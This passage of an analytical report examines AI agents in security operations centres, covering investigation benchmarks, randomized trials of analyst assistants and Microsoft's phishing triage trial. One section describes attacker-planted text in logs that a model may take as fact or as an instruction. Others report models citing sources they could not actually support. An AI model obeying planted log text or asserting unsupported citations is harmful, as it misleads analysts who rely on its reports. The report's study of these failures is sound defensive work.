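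The agents needed records of normal behaviour. When the researchers removed these records, the agents treated every anomaly as part of the attack, followed each one to more anomalies and never finished.

ProvAgent may also have a version of the empty-search problem. When the Leader runs out of leads and still can't fit the findings into a coherent attack, it treats them as false alarms. That is sensible if the logs are complete, but if they have gaps, the findings from a real attack might not fit together either.

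Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, measured what happens when logs are missing. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and used ten of them in their main comparison of eleven models. Each investigation began with three leads, only one of which came from the attack. The researchers worked out which records would be enough to prove each of the attacker's actions, and 70% of the actions required at least two. For example, one record may show that process 4012 created a file, while another shows which program was running as process 4012.

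On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove. When the researchers removed the network logs and kept only those from individual computers, the share of actions that the models' reports properly supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions the models had proved before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them, and they supported others for the first time. An agent's average score at one organisation may therefore be a poor guide to which attacks it will investigate well at another.

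### Correct answers without support

An AI may find the right records and still leave them out of its report. In the same test, the models found evidence for 44.3% of the actions, but the records they cited were enough to prove only 25.0%. An analyst who opened every cited record would be unable to confirm many of a report's true statements.

An AI can also give a correct answer that it had no way of knowing. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this with logs of AI agents that handle payments at a simulated bank. In one case, an agent paid a bill and gave "in-3" as its source for the account number. The researchers asked a second model which record the agent had cited, and it named the bill. The number did appear there, but the model had nothing to show that "in-3" meant the bill, so it should have answered that it couldn't tell.

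Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of the 28 cases like this, and 22 of its guesses were right. GPT-5.6 Luna named one in 21 cases, and 12 of its guesses were right. When the researchers supplied a table linking each label to its record, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched labels to records, and gave no answer when a link was missing, made no mistakes. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

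An ordinary accuracy score would count those 22 guesses as successes. But the guesses relied on what is usually true, and an attacker succeeds by making a case unusual. Asking a second model offers limited protection, because Sonnet and Luna made the same correct but unsupported guess in 11 cases. A SOC can reduce the problem by using ordinary code to check that each cited record exists and contains the value the AI reported. The analyst then only has to judge what the record means.

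### Evidence that an attacker wrote

Even a real, correctly cited record may mislead. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should treat logs as untrusted because attackers choose some of the text in them, such as file names. A language model may mistake that text for a fact about the case, or even for an instruction. Li and colleagues mention the same risk for the commands an attacker types. They suggest removing the parts of a command that do nothing and checking each record against the rest of the investigation. A separate agent that reviews the verdict, as in AIDA, won't help much if both agents read the same planted text.

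The entry for the Lisbon conference in the accountant's calendar lowered the probability of theft from 16% to about 0.6%, assuming that a search would find such an entry in 1% of thefts. But someone who controls her account can also edit her calendar. If thieves planted such entries often enough to raise that 1% to 10%, the probability of theft would be about 6%. The assistant should therefore check when the entry was created and from which device, and give more weight to records the thief can't change, such as those from the office door.

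### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published comparable triage results for the strongest models of late 2026. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond after a break-in, hints at progress. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks for detecting all eight things it had to find, including malicious programs and stolen data. But that is only one scenario, and an agent responding to a known break-in doesn't have to decide whether one happened.

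The closest evidence on how well recent models weigh hypotheses comes from repairs. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, collected 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults from online forums. Their agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, questioned a simulated user, kept a list of possible causes and chose one. Its diagnoses averaged 79.2 points out of 100, but would have averaged 89.2 if it had always chosen the best cause on its list. The gap was about as large with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. All three models therefore sometimes listed a better cause than the one they chose, though some of these errors may have been unavoidable because the simulated user couldn't always supply the fact that would have settled the matter.

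Challenging the leading hypothesis helped more here than it seems to have done in AIDA. One part of the agent identifies an observation that would count against the leading hypothesis, then asks the user about it. Removing this part lowered the average score from 79.2 to 74.0. Challenges may help most when they lead to another search. AIDA's Adversary could only comment on evidence that the Strategist had already collected, and the Judge never sent the Strategist back for more.

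The agent was also fairly good at resisting a wrong suggestion. In ten cases, the researchers had the user start by suggesting a plausible but incorrect cause. The agent adopted it in two, and its average score fell from 80 to 76. But an analyst who is convinced that the accountant is in Lisbon may be harder to contradict than a user with a broken pump, who mentions a theory once and has no reason to insist on it.

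## Are analysts faster and more accurate with AI help?

In most experiments so far, people with AI help worked faster and were often more accurate. But the gain depends heavily on the task, and nearly all the experiments tested only one or two steps of an investigation.

Four studies compare people doing security work with and without AI. For *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tested Dropzone AI's agent with people who work in SOCs or respond to break-ins. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant that Microsoft builds into its security software. Researchers at Australia's CSIRO ran the other two studies, mostly with people new to the work. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that picks out relevant evidence, and *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq,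 Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two chatbots.

| AI | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI's agent, file storage alert | 148 security staff | 68% correct | 97% correct | 45% faster |
| Dropzone AI's agent, login alert | The same 148 | 63% correct | 85% correct | 61% faster |
| Copilot for Security | 147 security professionals | 9.07 out of 15 | 9.74 out of 15 | 22% faster |
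| ContextBuddy | 13 people, mostly beginners | 65.4% correct | 86.5% correct | 24% less time |
| Llama2-7B, phishing emails | 34 non-experts | F1 of 0.81 | F1 of 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4, network traffic | 24 non-experts | F1 of 0.65 | F1 of 0.77 | – |

### Two alerts with Dropzone AI

A Cloud Security Alliance study found the largest gains. Participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files stored with AWS and one about failed logins that might have come from someone trying stolen passwords. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, the alliance randomly assigned people to use either Dropzone AI's agent or two ordinary security tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Answers counted as correct if participants rightly judged whether the alert needed further action.

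In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), analysts who used the agent gave wrong answers 3% of the time on the first alert, compared with 32% for the control group. On the second alert, the figures were 15% and 37%. The alliance advertises accuracy gains of "22–29%", meaning percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Virtualization Review puts the control group's accuracy at 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and four percentage points, and the four-point gain could easily be due to chance. The alliance's figures are probably the right ones, because they match the advertised range.

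The scores are harder to interpret. The alliance chose cases in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so both alerts probably called for action. If so, someone who called for action every time, without investigating, would have scored 100%. The study would then show that the agent helps people recognise attacks, but not that it helps them dismiss false alarms, which take up most of a SOC's time.

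The alliance also argues that the agent protects people from fatigue. Graders checked each investigation against seven criteria, and completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without the agent and by 16% with it. But two alerts give people little time to tire, and the second may simply have needed a shorter answer. Accuracy fell more among the agent's users, by 12 percentage points compared with five in the control group, so if a drop between alerts is a sign of fatigue, the agent's users tired more by this measure.

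The alliance didn't say in its announcement who paid for the study, but Dropzone AI benefits from it. Random assignment limits how far a vendor's interests can distort a result, because nobody can choose to put the better analysts in the AI group. But someone could still choose alerts that the product handles well, and that choice matters a lot when there are only two alerts. A buyer could rerun the comparison on alerts from its own SOC.

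Participants also knew which tools they had, so those with the impressive new product may have tried harder than those left with the old tools. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which suggests the control group wasn't discouraged, but confidence is a poor measure of effort. The ratings also show that people without the agent were about as confident as those with it, despite making many more mistakes. A better design would give everyone an AI assistant, but give some people a much weaker one, without telling them which they had.

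### Microsoft's early trial

Microsoft's trial is older, and its results are much more modest. In December 2023 and January 2024, 147 security professionals investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other a fraud run from a hijacked email account. Half of them, chosen at random, had Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on three tasks and wrote a summary of an incident.

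Copilot users scored 7% higher on the questions overall, and the clearest gain was in working out what the attackers' scripts did. On that task they averaged 3.97 out of 5, and the control group averaged 3.54. They scored 3.13 on questions about the facts of the incident, compared with 3.15 for the control group, and 2.97 on how to respond to the attack, compared with 2.95. Added together, these scores give an overall gain of only about 4%, and the sums don't match the published totals. Edelman and colleagues left out people who scored worse than random guessing, which may have removed different people from each calculation and could explain the mismatch.

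An early language model probably had the most to offer in script analysis, because many analysts read scripts slowly and the model could put them into plain English. The facts of the incident, by contrast, were already on the analyst's screen.

Copilot users were faster overall, but took 26% longer on the questions about responding to the attack. Those questions were the shortest task, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. That delay hardly matters in an hour-long investigation, but it would be a third of the time for an analyst who spends a minute on each alert.

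These speed figures are adjusted for accuracy. The researchers estimated how long the control group would have needed to do as well as the Copilot group, then compared that time with the Copilot group's. The adjustment assumes that people give better answers when they take more time. That is reasonable when people are giving up accuracy to work faster, but someone who can't read a script at all may not understand it any better after another ten minutes.

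An earlier round of the trial, in October 2023, tested 149 novices, who gained far more. Those using Copilot scored 35% higher on the questions than the control group. They also thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Many people in the control group gave up early, so five minutes probably understates the real saving. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust any study that relies on users' own estimates of the time they save.

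Microsoft ran this trial on its own product, so there is the same reason to suspect bias as in the Dropzone AI study. In the trial's favour, the published results include two tasks with no gain and one on which Copilot slowed professionals down. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's abilities, and that in real work an analyst must also figure out "what needs figuring out".

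The trial didn't test that step much and didn't test the verdict at all, because both cases were attacks and participants never had to decide whether something was harmless. Microsoft later studied triage in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025).

### Help for beginners

The two CSIRO studies tested other parts of the loop. ContextBuddy, which isn't a language model, selects the evidence an analyst should see. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and their co-authors trained it on the choices of simulated analysts, which were programs that had learned which kinds of network data helped them classify an alert. ContextBuddy shows a person the selected data, with charts of the evidence for and against each type of attack, and the person then classifies the alert.

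Thirteen people classified four alerts with all the data and four with only the data ContextBuddy selected. With the selected data, their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and their average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. The "unaided" condition also included AI-generated charts, so the study compares selected data with all the data, not AI help with none. Only one participant had ever used intrusion detection software, so the results suggest that beginners do better when software hides distracting data.

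The gain was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from one kind of alert, on which the underlying model had confused two classes. Nobody classified that kind correctly when shown all the data, but seven of the 13 people did when shown ContextBuddy's selection. One unusually confusing alert could therefore account for much of the result.

Participants then classified four more alerts in a mode that let them switch between ContextBuddy's selection and the full data. This was the nearest the study came to a back-and-forth investigation, and the benefit disappeared. Accuracy went back to 65.4% and the time per alert rose to 183 seconds. Some participants felt they had two versions of the AI and didn't know which to believe when the two disagreed. But this mode always came last in a session of up to two hours, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. An experienced analyst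 might also make much better use of the extra data.

Tariq and colleagues let people question the AI in two tasks. In the first, 34 people judged three emails without help and three with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. In the second, 24 people with a background in computer science judged samples of network traffic, first without help and then with GPT-4, which could run code to compare a sample with past traffic. None of the participants was a professional analyst.

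With GPT-4's help, people caught 75% of the intrusions, up from 59%, and were slightly less likely to raise a false alarm. GPT-4 alone caught only half, so people and the model seem to have detected different things. But everyone did the unaided samples first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The email task randomized the order, and its gain was small enough to be due to chance.

In the traffic task, the AI led people to correct 14 wrong answers and abandon five right ones, and people ignored good advice six times. In the email task, it led them to correct 14 wrong answers and abandon three right ones, and they ignored good advice eight times. People were more likely to follow Llama2-7B when its answers sounded certain, whether or not they were right. An assistant could therefore raise average accuracy while making the mistakes it states most confidently harder to catch.

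The conversations were short. About half of the questions about emails just asked for a verdict. In the traffic task, only one person did this, and the others asked for comparisons, unusual values or statistical tests. Those requests are much closer to an investigation in which a person proposes an explanation and the AI checks it. However, the participants already had the relevant sample, so neither they nor the AI had to find it among millions of records.

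### Better reports or longer ones

An investigation ends with a written report, and language models tend to write long ones. If graders reward length, they will overestimate how much AI helps analysts.

The summaries in Microsoft's trial show how this can happen. Security experts listed 15 key facts about the incident, and a language model counted how many each summary contained. Professionals included 6.95 facts on average with Copilot and 4.67 without it, an increase of 49%. Those using Copilot could paste in its summary. Nobody had instructed the grading model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the seven true facts.

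Without Copilot, novices included 5.89 of the same 15 facts in their summaries, more than the professionals did. With Copilot, they included 10.61, again well ahead of the professionals. Experience is unlikely to make people worse at finding the key facts, so the professionals were probably briefer or less patient. The count seems to measure how thoroughly people write at least as much as how well they understand the attack.

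The seven criteria in the Dropzone AI study may have a similar weakness, since an agent's report tends to list every step it took and its user can repeat them. The Cloud Security Alliance treats longer notes as a sign of rigour, although it concedes that short notes aren't always bad. Thorough reports do have some value, because the next analyst has to work from them and a missing internet address can add an hour to the work. But a grader should subtract points for false statements and padding.

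In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Google researchers Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) used human judges. They studied 18 of the company's security analysts, most with more than ten years' experience, and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, read the notes from each finished investigation and wrote a summary.

When the model worked alone, analysts preferred the original human summary in 61% of comparisons. They found factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and missing details in 35%. One summary gave an internal codename as the name of the malicious program. Another credited a support engineer with advice that a security analyst had given. Readers who don't already know the case can easily miss such mistakes.

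Analysts then edited some of the model's drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysts had to read up on each incident first, which may have hidden a larger time saving in the writing itself. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages preferred the edited drafts in 77% of comparisons and the original summaries in 11%.

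That is an impressive margin, but the edited drafts were also about 30% longer than the originals. The people editing the drafts knew they were in a study and may have taken more care than went into the originals, which were written on ordinary working days. Kramer and colleagues could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the study by having the judges compare the edited drafts with the summaries participants wrote from scratch. Five participants thought they wrote better summaries with the AI, five thought they did better without it, and three saw no difference.

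### Evidence from live work

Experiments leave out the workload, interruptions and local oddities of a real SOC, so some of the Microsoft researchers behind the 2024 trial have also studied organisations that use Copilot in their daily work. In one of these studies, from 2025, they found that Copilot use was associated with gains in productivity. They examined the number of alerts per incident, the chance that an analyst reopens a closed incident, the time taken to classify alerts about possible data leaks, and the time to resolve conflicts between the rules on a company's devices.

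The Microsoft researchers use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, because adopters might have improved without Copilot. Suppose adopters' average time to classify an alert fell from 60 minutes to 40, while other organisations' times fell from 60 minutes to 50 over the same months, perhaps because everyone's software improved. The researchers would attribute ten minutes of the 20-minute saving to Copilot, since the other ten would have happened anyway.

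The method is valid only if adopters would otherwise have improved at the same rate as everyone else, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A company that buys an AI assistant may also hire more analysts or fix its noisiest detection rules in the same quarter. It may also buy the assistant after a few terrible months, when its times would have recovered anyway. The researchers match adopters with similar organisations, but only on what the data records, which doesn't include factors such as a determined new security manager.

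The measures are also ambiguous. Analysts can classify alerts quickly by approving the AI's verdicts without reading them. Analysts normally reopen an incident when someone notices a mistake, so fewer reopened incidents could mean fewer mistakes or fewer people looking for them. To tell which, researchers would need to know the right answer for a sample of closed cases.

Live data still has advantages over laboratory data, because it includes harmless alerts in their real proportions and covers months of use instead of an hour. The study could also understate any benefit. The researchers count an organisation as an adopter if it uses Copilot at all, so its analysts may have used the assistant on only a few incidents. A large company could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving the assistant to randomly chosen teams first and to the others six months later.

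Fieldwork shows in more detail how AI might save time. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes the six months two graduate students spent in a company's fully remote SOC, where they handled alerts and built AI tools with the analysts. One tool translated analysts' questions into the specialised language that the company's log software required.

The students had found that when analysts couldn't write a search in a reasonable time, they contacted the employee concerned and waited for a reply. Some employees were on another continent, and others were too busy to respond. One analyst told the students that better searches gave analysts more data and reduced the need to contact people. If an assistant found the accountant's phone login history in a minute, it might save half a day of waiting for her to call back. Measuring only an analyst's time at the keyboard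 would miss most of that benefit.

But Hahn and colleagues rely on what analysts told them about the time saved, and the novices in Microsoft's trial badly misjudged how much time they saved. Continued use is somewhat better evidence. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. The tools also took time to build. Analysts had to write down searches they knew by habit, and this became a priority only after the SOC's director insisted.

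Banstola and colleagues report that the more analysts at the university SOC adjusted their AI companion, the more comfortable they were trusting it, and that their productivity improved as a result. The causation could run the other way, since analysts who already find a tool useful have more reason to spend time adjusting it. Greater trust is also a benefit only if the companion is reliable.

### The whole loop

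None of these studies ran a randomized trial that counted working analysts' wrong verdicts with and without an AI that proposes explanations, searches for evidence and responds to challenges. The Dropzone AI study comes closest in scale, but it used two simulated alerts and doesn't report how people challenged the agent. The records of analysts' GPT-4 queries at eSentire cover real work but have no comparison group.

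The study that comes closest to testing the full exchange is very small. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an early version of the university's companion, which ran on an open model from OpenAI. Two of the researchers, who had been working as entry-level analysts at the SOC, investigated eight real alerts between them. They investigated each alert once by hand and once with the companion, alternating which came first.

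| Order | By hand, average | With the companion, average | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 alerts) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| With the companion first (4 alerts) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |

The second attempt at an alert is quicker because the analyst already knows what happened. This exaggerates the companion's benefit in the first row and hides it in the second. Comparing only the first attempts avoids this problem. Those took 10.0 minutes with the companion and 15.9 without it, a saving of 37%. But the two figures come from different sets of four alerts, and the two people who investigated them had built the tool. The researchers present the result as a sign that the approach is feasible, not as proof of a gain.

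In one of their cases, the exchange with the analyst improved the companion's answer. A rule had flagged a possible attempt to slip commands into a website's database because the web traffic contained the word "Reverse". The companion relied on the alert and the sender's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic itself, it found that "Reverse(1)" was part of an image file's name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

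The analyst's challenge prevented a needless disruption because it prompted the companion to check evidence it hadn't examined. This is only one case, though, and the researchers didn't count how often a challenge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

A proper trial would have to be large, mainly because attacks are rare. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 malicious alerts in each group. If 2% of alerts were malicious, each group would have to investigate 10,000 alerts. At five minutes each, that is more than 100 eight-hour shifts per group.

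Researchers could avoid most of this work by replaying recorded attacks into a live SOC's sensors, as Kersten and colleagues did when they watched junior analysts. They could then decide at random, for each alert, whether the analyst gets AI help. Each analyst would work both with and without it, so differences in skill would matter less. People who didn't know which cases had involved AI would grade the verdicts. The main risk is that analysts would learn from the AI and use its methods on the alerts they investigate alone, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was. Tariq and colleagues saw hints of such learning in the email task, where people who started with the AI kept improving after they lost it.

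## Does the analyst's review improve on the AI's verdict?

An analyst may do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI would alone. Testing for this requires scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The largest trials of security assistants don't report the AI's score alone, but readers can work it out from one of them, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, which Microsoft's James Bono published in October 2025.

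### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into, for example, typing a password into a fake website. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts could open screenshots, cleaned attachments and a list of links before labelling an email "malicious" or "non-malicious". They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Fast, accurate analysts earned up to $85, and others who made an honest effort got at least $35.

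Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- 52 had no AI and saw the emails in random order
- 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent and a short reason for it, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue
- 59 got the emails in that same order but didn't know an AI was involved

The emails came from a set of 93, of which experts had identified 11 as malicious. The AI classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes for analysts to catch. To simulate a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and attached a believable reason borrowed from a harmless email. Bono turned other emails into false alarms.

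Each queue held five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, and the AI misjudged one of each. It therefore had 80% precision and 80% recall, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The analysts who saw its verdicts also learned that it was right about roughly 80% of the emails it labeled malicious and 95% of those it labeled harmless.

In the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails. Bono could calculate how the product would have performed by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the AI's verdicts on the others.

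With an AI that makes no mistakes, analysts working this way find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, and their F1 score rises from 0.53 to 0.93. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without AI reads more than eight emails for each attack, while a perfect filter leaves only the attacks. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to this shorter queue and 17% to the AI's verdicts and explanations. If 20% of emails are malicious and the AI has 80% precision and recall, the gain falls from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

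Microsoft's product announcement says the agent "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", but that figure is per minute of analysts' time. The share of attacks that analysts found rose only from 79% to 88%. Because the measure counts only analysts' time, an arrangement with no analysts would score best.

### The AI's own score

An AI that is always right has an F1 score of 1.00, so review cannot improve it. Analysts lowered the score to 0.93 by rejecting 12% of the real attacks the AI had flagged.

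The AI with planted errors is a fairer test, and probably a more realistic one. An AI that gets 11 out of 11 attacks right could still have a true recall as low as about 72%. Suppose the AI with planted errors receives 100 malicious emails and flags 80 of them, along with 20 harmless emails. Analysts confirmed 88% of this AI's true detections, which would be 70.4 of the 80. They also wrongly confirmed 54% of its false alarms, which would be 10.8 of the 20.

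| | AI alone | AI plus review of flagged emails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 80 | 70.4 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 29.6 |
| False alarms | 20 | 10.8 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The published figures are 0.88 for precision and 0.77 for F1, probably because Bono averaged the analysts' individual scores.

Analysts' review removed 9.2 false alarms but caused 9.6 more attacks to be missed. The total number of errors hardly changed, but missed attacks usually do more harm than false alarms. The trial's scoring gave four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, so review would have gained about 9 points and lost about 38.

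The small difference in F1 could easily be due to chance. Each of the 56 analysts who saw the AI's verdicts judged only one planted false alarm, so the true share of false alarms they would reject could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 60%. The fall in recall is more certain, because analysts who see only flagged emails can reject real attacks but can't find any that the AI missed. The pair's recall is the AI's recall multiplied by the share of flagged attacks that analysts confirm (0.80 × 0.88), so it can never exceed the AI's own.

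If analysts keep rejecting 46% of false alarms and 12% of real attacks, review reduces the total number of errors only when fewer than about 79% of the AI's flags are real attacks. If a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm, that threshold falls to about 49%. These figures are rough, because analysts would probably become more sceptical of a worse AI. But they suggest that having a person confirm every flag may be least useful where SOCs are most likely to want it, when the AI is accurate and attacks do serious damage.

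Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the paper never compares the analyst and AI together with the AI alone. Unlike many vendors' studies, though, it includes the confirmation rates needed to make that comparison. The comparison leaves out other reasons for looking at a flagged email, such as that someone may still have to find out who clicked on the link.

### When the AI says "harmless"

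The trial's most worrying result is that analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed 46% of the email attacks that the AI had wrongly called harmless, while analysts working without AI missed 17% of them. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The attacks were real phishing emails that the AI had originally recognised, so they may have been easier to spot than the ones an AI would really miss. But Bono chose false reasons that didn't obviously conflict with the email, while a real AI's explanation might be poor enough to reveal its mistake.

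The AI's verdict seems mainly to have changed how much evidence analysts wanted before calling an email malicious. Without AI, they caught 83% of these attacks but also flagged 35% of harmless emails. With the verdict, they caught 54% and flagged 14%. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones hardly changed (d' went from 1.3 to 1.2), but their criterion rose from about −0.3 to 0.5. Benk and Miller's word puzzles couldn't show whether an AI that mostly recommends dismissal makes analysts more reluctant to call something an attack, but it apparently did here.

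At least some of this reliance was reasonable. The analysts knew that 95% of the AI's "harmless" verdicts were correct, so it made sense to demand more evidence before disagreeing. They scored higher on these emails than the analysts without AI, and would have scored slightly higher still by agreeing with the AI every time. The trial penalized a missed attack only four times as much as a false alarm, which gave analysts who were trying to earn points a reason to accept the AI's "harmless" verdicts.

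Bono concludes that analysts don't "rubber-stamp" the AI's verdict when it calls an email malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts confirmed 54% of the planted false alarms, and those without AI flagged 48% of the same emails, a difference that could be due to chance. But with so few judgements, the verdicts could have raised the share flagged by as much as 25 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13, so the trial can't rule out a good deal of rubber-stamping.

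Bono also reports that analysts with AI spent 53% more time on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but the whole queue would then have taken 50 seconds, barely long enough to open 25 folders.) The extra time might come from more careful checking, or partly from the order of the emails. Analysts with AI always saw flagged emails first, when they were still learning the task, while those without AI saw malicious emails at random points. Times for the group that had the same order without the verdicts could show how much of the difference was due to the order, but the paper doesn't report them.

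Doctors have made similar mistakes. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists working without AI missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays. When an AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, their false positive rate rose from 51.4% to more than 80%.

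Effort, as well as trust, may affect whether analysts correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In a SOC, agreeing with a dismissal usually takes one click, while escalating the case means explaining why. A designer could make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason for either choice.

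Analysts in the university SOC also corrected the AI mostly in one direction. Banstola and colleagues recorded seven cases in which an analyst flatly contradicted their AI companion, and in all seven the companion had proposed "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as harmless. Only one was a clear mistake by the companion, which had found a malicious program's fingerprint in the alert's reference notes and reported it as if the program were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. For example, analysts saw no reason to treat some suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked as an attack.

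Analysts overturned none of the companion's 38 "harmless" verdicts. The verdicts may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently. If one in 20 were wrong and analysts caught half of such mistakes, they would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of correcting none of the 38.

Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater danger than hallucination (making things up). They mainly feared missing an attack because they trusted an AI that had labeled it harmless. Many still wanted to adopt AI, partly because of pressure from competitors.

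### Closing harmless verdicts unseen

Analysts tend to agree when the AI judges an email harmless, so Bono concludes that showing them those emails has little benefit. If so, the product's practice of closing them unseen would save a lot of time with little loss.

Suppose the AI has called 2,000 emails harmless and 100 of them are attacks, the same proportion as in the trial. A SOC could close them all without review, or have analysts review them with or without seeing the AI's verdict.

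| What happens to the 2,000 emails | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The AI closes them unseen | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 54 | 266 |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 83 | 665 |

Leaving aside analysts' time, closing the emails without review is best only if a missed attack is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Above that, it is better for analysts to review the emails with the AI's verdict shown, and above about 14 times, with the verdict hidden. Bono's conclusion therefore fits the trial's scoring, which treated a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm, but many SOCs would put the ratio much higher.

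Reading 2,000 emails at about two minutes each takes around 67 hours. That is more than an hour of reading for each of the 54 attacks, plus the work of dealing with five false alarms. This may be too much time to spend on ordinary phishing, since most phishing emails never lead to a stolen account, but it would be well worth spending on an attack that could shut down a hospital.

This is a reason to be careful about extending the arrangement beyond email. According to Microsoft's product page, a preview version of the same agent now handles some cloud and identity alerts. It closes the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. The identity alerts include ones about accounts that attackers took over by trying common passwords on many users. The page cites "controlled evaluations" of the agent's accuracy, but this trial covered only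 emails. If the agent wrongly closed an alert about the Toronto accountant's account, the thief could go on reading her messages.

A SOC could also tune the AI to flag more alerts. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggested that models should "tend more towards false positives". This suits a SOC that closes alerts without review when the AI judges them harmless, because analysts can correct false alarms but will never see the attacks the AI misses. Suppose a more cautious setting caught 95% of attacks and half its flags were false alarms. If analysts confirmed flags at the same rates as in the trial, the AI and analysts together would catch 84% of attacks instead of 70%, but their precision would fall from 87% to 62%. Analysts would have more alerts to review, though still far fewer than if they reviewed them all.

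The phishing trial gives a SOC a strong reason to hide the AI's verdict from analysts who check a random sample of what the AI closes. Reviewers who saw the verdict missed nearly three times as many of the AI's mistakes as those who didn't, so showing it would make the AI look more reliable than it is.

Lawyers have run into this problem when using software to sort documents for a lawsuit. They sample the rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that reviewers may be biased if they know they are seeing only rejected documents. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) suggests mixing blind assessments into the normal review.

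However, reviewers can still be wrong when the AI's verdict is hidden from them. In the example above, reviewers without the verdict would flag 748 of the 2,000 emails, but only 83 of those would be attacks. A manager who trusted their answers would think the AI was wrong about 37% of its dismissals, when the true figure is 5%. More experienced people therefore need to check whatever the reviewers flag. The SOC should also add some known attacks to the sample to measure how many the reviewers miss.

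InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes a security company's system that borrows from factory inspection. Reviewers check a sample from each batch of the AI's analyses. If they reject batches often, the samples get larger and the limits stricter. If quality stays high, some batches pass without a detailed check. This saves work, but a long run of good batches mostly shows that the AI handles familiar activity well. An attacker could use a new method just when the SOC has relaxed its checks, so some random sampling should continue however good the results are.

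### When people and AI do better together

The phishing trial fits a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

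It mattered a great deal which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments they cite used the same set-up for different tasks:

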